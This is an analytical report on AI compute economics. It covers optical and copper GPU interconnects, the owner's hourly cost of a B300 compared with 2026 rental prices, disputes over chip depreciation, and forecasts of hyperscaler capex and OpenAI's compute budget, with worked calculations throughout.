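Google has used optical circuit switches since its TPU v4. These switches set up a fixed path for light between two ports, and can steer the light with tiny movable mirrors. A conventional packet switch converts the light to an electrical signal and reads each packet's address before sending it on. Thürmer and colleagues assume a delay of about 10 nanoseconds through a circuit switch, compared with 300 through a packet switch. Scale-up networks can extend well beyond a rack, as in Google's Ironwood groups, which have thousands of chips.

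Circuit switches direct a signal that is already light, which is a different job from CPO's, so a network can use both. They change paths too slowly to follow each token, so operators have to plan the paths around predictable traffic. Google also connects each chip directly to only a few neighbours, so data for distant chips has to pass through others. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that this layout works well for regular exchanges but can cause congestion when it is hard to predict which experts tokens will go to.

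Circuit switches are also common outside the scale-up group. *PCCL* (2025) describes data centres that use them between racks and use electrical links inside each rack.

Huawei has taken another approach, connecting 384 accelerators in a fully optical group with pluggable transceivers. This avoids the wait for CPO but uses a lot of power. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that pluggable optics would have added 20 kilowatts to a 120-kilowatt rack of 72 GPUs.

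### Why copper may last longer

Copper is cheap, uses little power and needs no lasers. Bernadskiy and colleagues give a figure of 5 picojoules per bit for both passive copper and the most efficient optics. At that rate, a link carrying 14.4 terabits a second, about what NVIDIA planned for each Rubin GPU, needs 72 watts. Pluggable optics typically use 20 picojoules per bit, which raises the link's power to 288 watts, or about an eighth of Rubin's maximum power.

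NVIDIA has also found ways to get more from copper. Rubin sends data in both directions at once over the same wires, which doubles their capacity. For Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA plans to fit 144 GPU packages in one rack. Patel and colleagues think attaching copper cables directly to the chip's package could double the speed again, and would be much simpler to manufacture than CPO.

Many customers may gain little from the larger groups. In the DeepSeek test, the rack gained its advantage by spreading experts over at most 32 GPUs, well within a copper-linked group of 72. Demand for larger groups depends on models having more experts, contexts getting longer or users wanting faster responses.

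Copper's short reach is still a problem. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate it at about one metre at current speeds, half of Patel and colleagues' estimate, and expect it to shrink to tens of centimetres when speeds double. Lightmatter has an interest in a low estimate, but both groups agree that copper can't link many racks.

### The timetable for 2027 and 2028

NVIDIA expects to combine copper and optical links in NVL576, a future system with 576 GPUs, according to UDN's *集邦：2028年 CPO 將大幅放量*, a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's forecast. This system is different from the Rubin Ultra rack with 144 GPU packages, which also contains 576 pieces of GPU silicon but uses copper. In January, Patel and colleagues expected co-packaged optics (CPO) to enter NVIDIA's GPU systems mainly with the 2028 Feynman generation.

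Amazon may adopt optical scale-up links at about the same time. Celestial AI, which develops them, estimates that its annualized sales could reach $1 billion by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues believe most of this would come from Amazon's Trainium 4 chip, but that is an inference from a supplier's forecast.

A common standard would make it easier for other companies to follow. The Optical Compute Interconnect agreement aims to let optical parts from different suppliers work with different chips and network protocols. UDN's *400G CPO邁向量產 產業聚焦封測、熱管理與標準化三大關鍵* reports that major chip and cloud companies support the agreement. Heat can warp the package and misalign its optical parts, according to the same article, which summarises DIGITIMES research.

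Some of the hardware is still at an early stage. On 3 December 2026, Ayar Labs and the chip designer MediaTek announced finished designs for a family of optical engines aligned with the standard, Business News This Week reported, but they had not yet delivered the first chips for customers to evaluate.

TrendForce forecasts that shipments of optical engines will rise 18-fold from 2027 to 2028. If shipments grew steadily at that rate, a six-month delay would cut the 2028 total to about a quarter of the forecast (1 ÷ √18). The forecast also combines co-packaged and near-packaged engines, so it is a poor guide to how many GPUs will have optical scale-up links.

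DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal about the future of AI* (2026) forecasts that the CPO market will grow by 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, or 34-fold in total, and that scale-up uses will overtake scale-out uses before 2030. A cautious forecast would include almost no gain from optical scale-up before 2028 and only a small one that year.

### Turning less waiting into lower cost

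Suppose that chips spend 30% of a job's run time waiting for data, and optical links reduce this share to 15%. The increase in output per hour is

(1 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 1.21

A job that used to take 100 hours, including 30 spent waiting, would now take about 82. If the system cost the same, output per dollar would rise by 21%, the equivalent of six to seven months of ordinary chip progress.

The optics will probably cost extra. If they raise the cost of owning and running the system by 5%, the gain falls to 16% (1.214 ÷ 1.05). A 10% increase reduces the gain to 10%, and an increase of about 21% eliminates it.

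The 30% is only an example. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a study in which expert traffic took 47% of the time for one pass through a model, even on a fast scale-up network. A job that rarely waits for data would gain almost nothing from optical links.

In the compute identity, this gain raises utilisation and leaves peak FLOP/s unchanged. A forecaster also has to multiply it by the share of new systems with optical groups. If a quarter of spending in 2029 went to such systems and each gave 16% more output per dollar, average output per dollar across new purchases would rise by 4%. That is much less than the threefold gains in some simulations, but more than the likely saving from CPO in the scale-out network.

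### Computing with light

Photonic computing would use light for the arithmetic itself. Beams of light passing through optical components can multiply and add many numbers at once, using little energy for the arithmetic. But the signals are analogue, so noise limits their precision, and converting numbers between digital and optical form takes energy. Memory and many other operations would still be electronic. Forecasts to 2030 need prices, sales volumes and shipping dates. They seldom include photonic computing because it has no record of large-scale use in AI data centres from which to take these figures.

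## Working out the price of an hour of computing

An owner can calculate the cost of an hour of computing from the hardware's purchase price and a few assumptions. Market rents can fall below that cost or rise well above it, and they rose sharply in 2026.

### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

An owner has to recover the purchase price, with interest, from the hours it sells or uses:

cost per hour = (capital cost × recovery factor + yearly running costs) ÷ hours sold per year

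The recovery factor is the equal yearly payment that repays one dollar over n years at interest rate r:

recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 10% annual discount rate over five years, the capital recovery factor is 0.264, so hardware that cost $100,000 has to bring in $26,400 a year on top of its running costs to break even.

NVIDIA's B300 is the Blackwell Ultra chip sold in conventional eight-GPU servers. ITHome, citing the Financial Times, puts the price of a B300 system outside China at about $600,000. If the system has eight GPUs, that is $75,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. Networking might add $15,000 per GPU, or a sixth of the total hardware cost, in line with the cluster studies by Patel and Cottier and their colleagues. The capital cost would then be $90,000 per GPU.

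SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.08 kilowatts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each GB300 costs about $1,500 a year.

The cost of the site is harder to estimate. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that capacity costs roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. This probably covers only the building, cooling and power equipment, although Feeley takes it to include servers. A gigawatt would hold 480,000 GB300s, and at Epoch AI's prices the chips alone would cost over $20 billion. Zuckerberg's figure works out to about $31,000 per GPU, or $3,700 a year over 20 years at 10%. Adding an assumed $2,000 for repairs and staff brings running costs to $7,200 a year.

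If the owner sells 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, each hour costs

($90,000 × 0.264 + $7,200) ÷ 7,008 = $4.42

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the yearly running costs alone.

| Input | Base case | Alternatives | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 5 years | 3 years / 6 years | $6.19 / $3.98 |
| Interest rate | 10% | 6% / 14% | $4.08 / $4.77 |
| Share of hours sold | 80% | 60% / 95% | $5.89 / $3.72 |
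| Price of an eight-GPU server | $600,000 | $770,000 / $1.2 million | $5.38 / $7.80 |

The two higher server prices are the ends of the range of US listings in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The purchase price affects the result most. Useful life and the share of hours sold matter about equally over these ranges, and the interest rate matters much less. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 21 cents. But errors in several inputs can compound. A three-year life, 14% interest and 60% of hours sold would give $8.75, while a six-year life, 6% interest and 95% sold would give $3.06.

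Large buyers probably pay less. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $2.36 an hour for the GB300, which fits these assumptions only if the buyer spends about $51,000 per GPU and keeps it in use at all times.

The share of hours sold is separate from utilisation, because a customer can rent a chip all day and use only a third of its peak speed. The GB300's peak 16-bit speed is 2.5 petaFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation and $4.42 an hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.6 million. At that rate, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would cost nearly $10 million to train.

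### Allowing for falling rents

The $4.42 figure holds only if the chip earns the same rent every year. In a well-supplied market, an old chip competes with new ones that offer more performance for the same money. If performance per dollar rises by 40% a year, the old chip's rent has to fall by about 29% a year (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4) to stay competitive.

An owner who expects this has to charge more at the start. Recovering the same costs over five years would require a rent that starts at $7.30 and then falls to $5.21, $3.72, $2.66 and $1.90.

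Freedom Bunker cites the price tracker Liquid Compute for a US rent of $7.19 per B300-hour in late November 2026. That is 63% above the level cost of $4.42, and at that rent the owner would get back the $90,000 in just over two years. But it's slightly below the $7.30 the owner would need if rents were about to start falling, so the owner's profit depends on what happens to rents in later years.

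### How rents fell and then rose

The price of renting an H100 started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8 during the first rush for the chip, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. By October 2024 it had dropped to about $2. Willison (2024) summarises the article's reasons for the drop: companies resold computing they had reserved, more developers adapted open models instead of training their own, and fewer new companies set out to build large models.

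SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year contracts, which smaller customers typically sign, shows prices rising from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites data from the company Silicon Data showing that prices rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives a September price from Ornn, a company that brokers and tracks GPU rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from the same week in October.

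| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, later over $8 | Market rates |
| October 2024 | About $2 | Market rates |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| August 2026 | Nearly $3 | Silicon Data index |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |

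Part of the rise was a recovery from rental prices that were below cost. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) puts an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000–320,000. Assuming the middle of that range and half the B300's power and site costs, an H100 costs its owner $1.81 an hour on a contract where the customer pays for every hour. The contract price was 6% below this cost in October 2025 and 30% above it in March 2026.

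The mid-October figures differ by 29% because one is what customers paid and the other is what providers asked. SemiAnalysis explains that a provider usually keeps its on-demand price fixed for long periods and changes it only when nearly all its chips are rented or too many are idle. Posted prices can therefore lag behind contract prices. The gap is wider for newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" B300 price of $10.85 in late November, about 50% above Liquid Compute's figure. Joining two trackers' series could create a false price rise or hide a real one, so a forecaster should measure changes within one series.

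Nebius, a neocloud (a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), raised its on-demand list prices on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable reported.

| GPU | Before | From 1 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

In November, Colette Kress told investors that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction, according to Observer. She also said that Hopper contracts were renewing at up to double their original rate, though SemiAnalysis had heard earlier in the year of H100 contracts renewing at their original rate.

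### Two sets of figures from one source

Press reports disagree about how much rents rose in 2026, although they cite the same blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used Ornn's data.

| GPU | Asianet Newsable | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
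| A100 | Some increase | 9% |

Both reports describe these figures as increases since January. But Asianet Newsable says a16z also compared current rents with what they would have been if they had fallen in a straight line over a six-year life. Those gaps ranged from 9% to 143%, which are also the lowest and highest figures in the Russian report. The Russian figures are therefore probably these gaps, not increases since January.

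The H100 figures support this. A straight-line benchmark would have fallen about 13% in the nine or ten months after January, so a 35% rise in rent would put it about 55% above the benchmark (1.35 ÷ 0.87 = 1.55). The H200 figures don't fit, because a 160% rise should put the rent about 200% above the benchmark. The post may have used different dates or starting prices for its two comparisons. The 160% and 35% figures are the better measures of growth since January, but the H200's increase remains doubtful.

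A16z also has an interest in this market. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's cryptocurrency fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn. This is a reason to check the data against other trackers, though it doesn't make the data wrong. Silicon Data's series shows the H100's price rising by roughly half between January and August, and the B200's by only 10–20%.

The timing also differs between sources. According to the Russian report, which uses Ornn data, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January level and recovered from April. SemiAnalysis' contract prices rose throughout that quarter. Tunguz, also using Ornn, gives $2.31 for the B200 in early March and $4.95 in late April. Measured from March instead of January, the B200 price more than doubled in under two months.

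### Testing the causes

Growing demand is the best-supported explanation. As described earlier, Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year. With that much more supply, rents would have fallen if demand had stayed the same. SemiAnalysis links the demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. It reports that customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

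The H200's rent rose much more than the H100's in the a16z data, which suggests that inference was an important part of the demand. The two chips do arithmetic equally fast, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which helps most with inference. Tunguz also finds that jumps in B200 rents coincide with major model releases. This is weaker evidence, because companies release models so often that many jumps would fall near a release by chance.

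Memory shortages raised the cost of new servers. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Purchasing records from eRacks (2026), a small server maker, show server memory costing about four times as much per gigabyte. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled projects. According to The New Indian Express, TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

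The direct effect of this on hourly costs is too small to explain the rise in rents. Each extra $10,000 in hardware cost per GPU adds 38 cents an hour. If the $7.19 B300 rent was 60% above its launch level, it rose by about $2.70. To account for that, hardware costs would have had to rise by about $72,000 per GPU, nearly as much as the $75,000 used above for the GPU and its share of the server. Memory probably raised rents more by delaying new supply than by adding to hardware costs.

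Shortages of power and building space can also delay supply, but the rental data can't separate their effect from that of a chip shortage. At 2026 prices, an owner with limited power does better to keep old chips than to replace them with more efficient ones, unless the old chips would sell for a good price. The power for one B300 can run about two H100s. Rented 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour each, two H100s bring in an average of $4.38 an hour over the year. A B300 rented equally often at $7.19 an hour brings in $5.75, but recovering its purchase cost takes $2.71 of that, which leaves $3.04.

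### NVIDIA's margin and its new prices

The component costs NVIDIA is absorbing have begun to reduce its gross margin. The margin was 75.0% in the quarter ending in July, according to NVIDIA (2026), and 74.8% in the next quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress expects it to reach a low of 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then rise to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, when the new prices take effect.

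If the margin fell from 74.8% to 71.5%, production costs would rise from $25.20 to $28.50 per $100 of sales, an increase of 13%. Some of that increase comes from the switch to Rubin, which may cost more to make relative to its price.

If costs then stayed the same, NVIDIA would need to raise prices by about 4% to reach a margin of 72.5%, or by about 13% to get back to 74.8%. On a $43,000 chip, those increases would add 6 and 21 cents to the hourly cost in the base case. The actual increase could be larger because memory may keep getting more expensive. NVIDIA's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts.

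### Why cheaper production and higher rents can coexist

Suppose cloud companies have 1,000 identical chips, each costing $3 an hour to own and run. At a rent of $3 an hour, customers want exactly 1,000 chips. Then better AI models make each hour more valuable, and customers want 1,500 at the same price. If no more chips can arrive for a year, the rent rises until a third of this demand drops out, perhaps to $5. A new chip that does the same work for $2 won't lower the rent until it is available in large numbers. Until then, owners of the existing chips earn $2 an hour per chip above their costs.

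On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced NVIDIA chips abroad. Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from the middle of the month, while US rents fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 as operators in South-East Asia put their chips up for sale. A B300 cost the same to make for either market. In China, an eight-GPU server sold for about $3 million.

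Dwarkesh argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that if an H100 could run an AI system that did the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, or ten times the mid-October transaction price. He also notes the objection that each software engineer would be worth less if there were millions more of them. His figure is best read as an upper limit on what some customers might pay. Competition between chip owners would keep the rent below it unless chips stayed very scarce.

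### Who pays which price

The table compares prices for Blackwell Ultra chips, except that the last row includes some GB200s.

| Customer or owner | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Large owner, Ibarra and colleagues' estimate | $2.36 |
| Owner in the base case | $4.42 |
| Renter at Liquid Compute's US rate | $7.19 |
| On-demand customer at Nebius' list price | $9.50 |
| Google, in its reported contract with SpaceX | About $11.20 |

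The last figure comes from Dwarkesh's report that Google pays $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. He argues that AI labs pay extra for large, secure clusters, which they can't get on the spot market. The deal may also include services that the other prices don't cover.

When rents rise, a company that owns its chips gives up more income by using them itself, though it pays no more for them. If a B300 costs the company $4.42 an hour but could be rented out for $7.19, an internal project has to be worth at least $7.19 for each hour it uses the chip.

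Older long-term contracts protect customers from price increases until the contracts expire. A company that signed a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 was paying about 40% less than the market price a year later, just before it had to renew. For new contracts, Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum length from one year to three.

Spot renters pay the new price immediately and may find nothing available. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that some customers were offering Amazon's cloud $14 an hour for a B200. ARPU reported that Amazon also raised prices by 20% for short-term reservations of its most powerful GPUs.

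A forecaster has to combine these prices for each company. Suppose a developer gets 80% of its hours from contracts at $3 and 20% from the spot market at $5, for an average of $3.40. If the spot price rises by 40%, the average rises by only 12%, to $3.80. If a quarter of the contracts then renew at double the old rate, the average reaches $4.40. Contract renewals can therefore keep raising a developer's costs after the spot price has stopped rising.

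### The dispute over depreciation

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, said in late 2025 that large cloud companies were assuming unrealistically long lives. UDN reports that he called this practice fraud.

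Changing the assumed life of servers can change a company's reported costs by billions of dollars. Feeley notes that Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five. DSHR (2025), a technology blog, quotes an estimate by The Economist that a three-year life would take $780 billion off the combined value of five large companies. The estimate assumes that investors would keep paying the same multiple of reported profit. Changing the depreciation period doesn't change the cash a company earns, so the actual loss in value could be much smaller.

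*Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR, 2026) makes the stronger version of the argument by comparing AI chips with Bitcoin-mining machines, which earn most of their income early. If a chip's rent falls by 29% a year, it earns 35% of its five-year income in the first year and 60% in the first two. Equal yearly depreciation would record only 20% of the chip's cost after one year and 40% after two, so the accounts would overstate its remaining value.

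Blockworks' *Friday charts* quotes NVIDIA's reply, in which Kress said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Rents are better evidence of a chip's value, because a chip can be busy without earning much. They show that H100s and even A100s still bring in useful income. On the assumptions used above, an H100's running costs are about 66 cents per hour sold, and its mid-October rent was four times that. A general claim that AI chips become worthless within two or three years is hard to defend after 2026.

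But these rents come from a shortage, so they can't be used to predict what a B300 will earn in 2031. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open models can keep older chips useful, but Ornn has a commercial interest in an active rental market. Two investors told Newcomer they had declined to back companies in this business because the shortage might be temporary. Companies that bought chips in 2026 paid more for them and would be hurt most by a fall in rents.

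Some industry statements are also exaggerated. In *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, 고 quotes the chief executive of the cloud company Crusoe as saying that H100s now earn more than when they first arrived in 2023. That may be true of Crusoe's own contracts, but market rents were still well below the original $4.70.

### A forecast that failed

SemiAnalysis' contract price reached its low in October 2025 and then rose by 38% in five months. Yet that October, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a prediction by Cast AI, a company that helps customers manage cloud costs, that prices would fall sharply in the coming quarters. Cast AI's evidence was that one H100 rental on Amazon's cloud was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024, and that new generations of chips were expected to push out the old ones.

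Cast AI was right about the past fall in prices and the arrival of better chips, but it wrongly expected prices to keep falling when demand was about to grow faster than supply. SemiAnalysis made the same error, describing a buyers' market in which prices would keep declining in the medium to long term. So did Latent Space, which later acknowledged in *H100 prices are melting UP* that the slump it had described in 2024 did not last.

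Forecasts of rising rents can fail in the same way. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep going up, and they did for several months, but B300 rents were falling in the US by late November. H100 rents fell by about three-quarters from their 2023 peak and then recovered only part of the loss, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from either the fall or the rise.

For a forecast several years ahead, the owner's cost is a better starting point than the latest rent. Today's rent still matters for the first year or two, especially for companies that own few chips. If B300 rents dropped from $7.19 to $4.42 over three years, they would fall by 15% a year. Combined with chips that offer 40% more performance per dollar each year, that would give renters about 65% more computing per dollar each year (1.4 ÷ 0.85). If the shortage lasted and rents stayed the same percentage above cost, renters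 would gain only the 40%.

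## Projecting budgets and how they respond to cheaper computing

Forecasting AI compute requires an estimate of the budget as well as the cost of an hour of computing. Cloud companies report what they invest, chip makers report what they sell, and AI developers tell investors what they plan to pay. Much of this is the same money passing from one company to another, so adding the figures overstates the budget.

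### Counting each dollar once

Suppose an AI developer pays a cloud company $10 billion. The cloud company spends $7 billion of it on servers, NVIDIA receives $5 billion of that, and NVIDIA pays a memory maker $1 billion. Adding these payments gives $23 billion, more than three times the $7 billion spent on servers.

OpenAI's contracts create the same kind of chain. 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Oracle and an eight-year, $138 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud. The Amazon agreement averages about $17 billion a year, which is a cost for OpenAI and revenue for Amazon. The servers Amazon buys to fulfil it are part of its own capital expenditure (capex).

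Leases can also cause a forecast to miss spending or count it twice. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. A forecast based only on Meta's capex would miss the $33 billion that its partners invest. A forecast that included both the partners' investment and Meta's later rent would count much of the money twice.

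Guarantees become spending only if something goes wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has provided $105 billion of credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. NVIDIA also has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds to sell them hardware and take a share of the rent above a guaranteed minimum.

The simplest approach is to count spending when a company buys equipment or constructs a building. Capital expenditure (capex) is then the starting point, and suppliers' sales and developers' plans serve as checks.

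### Capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027

The table shows capex for the four largest US cloud and AI companies, in billions of dollars. The 2025 column uses company forecasts from *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, a Greek news report by Reporter.gr. The rest comes from Fitzgerald and from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

| Company | 2025 forecast | 2026 forecast, January | 2026 forecast, October | Spent in Q3 2026 |
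|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 125 | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 91–93 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 70–72 | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 94 | Over 140 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | Over 380 | Over 640 | 720–740 | 210 |

These forecasts imply growth of about 90% in 2026. The rate is approximate because Microsoft's 2025 figure covers its financial year to June 2026. Third-quarter spending grew at a similar rate, up 84% from a year earlier.

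To reach their forecasts, Alphabet would need to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49–59 billion, both far above their third-quarter totals. Subtracting Fitzgerald's quarterly figure from Amazon's forecast would give a misleading remainder, because the forecast covers cash capex while Fitzgerald's figure includes finance leases.

None of the four has given a figure for 2027, though Amazon and Alphabet expect large increases. Fitzgerald thinks the group will probably spend about $1 trillion. Other forecasts cover different companies. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports estimates from the credit-rating firm Moody's, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's estimates. The remaining rows come from Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, LaC News24's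 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) and Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026).

| Forecaster | What the total covers | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The four companies above | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion | 37% |
| Moody's | The four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion | About 25% |
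| Bank of America | Large cloud companies | – | Up to $1.16 trillion | – |
| UBS | All AI capex | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 40% |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | 60% |
| Morgan Stanley | Eight companies | – | About $1.6 trillion | – |

The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals. TrendForce's is the highest, but some of the extra spending it forecasts won't buy more computing. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60% mainly because of higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for payment in advance. The revision raises forecast spending for 2027 by about 7% (1.6 ÷ 1.5) but may not increase the number of chips installed that year.

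About a third of capex appears to go to accelerators. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment on servers and networks, and the rest on data centres. In the cost estimates by Cottier and colleagues, accelerators make up about half (49%) of the hardware cost. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.65 × 0.49 = 0.32.

### Checking capex against NVIDIA's sales

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, up 71%, and other customers for $47.5 billion, up 195%. The $60.1 billion is about 29% of capex by the four companies in the first table over nearly the same period, which is close to the one-third estimate. However, NVIDIA's figure includes more than accelerators and probably covers cloud companies beyond those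 four.

NVIDIA's sales to these companies grew a little more slowly than their capex. A shift towards custom chips or higher spending on buildings could explain this. Sales to other customers grew faster, so a forecast based on four companies would miss part of the market.

NVIDIA expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly revenue would rise by only about 4%.

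For fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, NVIDIA raised its forecast of revenue growth from about 70% to 75%. Its $390 billion of supply commitments provides a way to check this. NVIDIA expects to take $203 billion of these supplies in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72.5%, production costs are 27.5% of revenue, so that much supply could support

$203 billion ÷ 0.275 = $738 billion of revenue

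Growth of 75% would give the same total if fiscal 2027 revenue were about $422 billion. The last three quarters of that year come to about $342 billion, including the January forecast, so the first quarter would need to be about $80 billion. That is plausible, since second-quarter revenue was $96.2 billion. The growth forecast is therefore consistent with what NVIDIA has ordered, though customers could still buy less than NVIDIA expects. The commitments shouldn't be added to NVIDIA's sales, because they are for parts that go into the chips it sells.

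### OpenAI's plans and financing

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported a figure of $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that projected spending of $856 billion for 2026–2030. That figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

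The $856 billion averages $171 billion a year, but OpenAI is spending much less than that now. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of $105 billion. With 2026 revenue of about $36 billion, its total outlays would be roughly $81 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Those totals include salaries and all other cash expenses as well as computing.

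If OpenAI spent $50 billion on computing in 2026, its spending would have to grow by about 65% a year to total $856 billion by 2030. Spending in the final year would be about $366 billion, more than the $350 billion of revenue OpenAI expects, so its actual plan probably starts higher or grows more slowly towards the end.

OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the five years, less than the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan explains that OpenAI's planned spending could rise while its projected cash use fell because partners finance much of the construction. Those partners' capex already includes that cost, which is another reason not to add OpenAI's plan to the cloud companies' budgets.

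The plan also depends on outside money. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

### The rising cost of training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, doubling about every 6.6 months. Training compute has grown faster, at 5-fold a year since 2020. If the two estimates covered the same models and years, each dollar would have bought about 43% more training compute every year (5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43).

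Total budgets have grown much more slowly than training costs. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost $150 billion in 2030, nearly as much as OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing in an average year. At that rate, a single run would soon use up a developer's whole budget, although Epoch AI says its scaling trends appear set to continue through 2030. A forecaster should expect cost growth to slow towards the growth rate of total spending, unless developers devote a much larger share of their computing to single training runs.

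### Limits on further growth

Physical constraints have the most predictable timing. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so developers have already started most of the very large sites that will open before the end of 2028. Construction can also run late. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were slow to deliver capacity, even though demand still exceeded supply.

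Connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take longer than building it. Key4biz reports waits of several years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, and several US projects are planning their own power plants. Memory for AI systems is almost fully booked for 2027 and 2028. Packaging capacity is also tight, and NVIDIA has signed new agreements with packaging and substrate suppliers and may pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. In the short term, a larger budget may just raise the price of these scarce parts.

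Financing has tightened as well. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running the business and paying for capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported $32.8 billion of cash from operations in the third quarter, less than the $34.9 billion it spent on capex.

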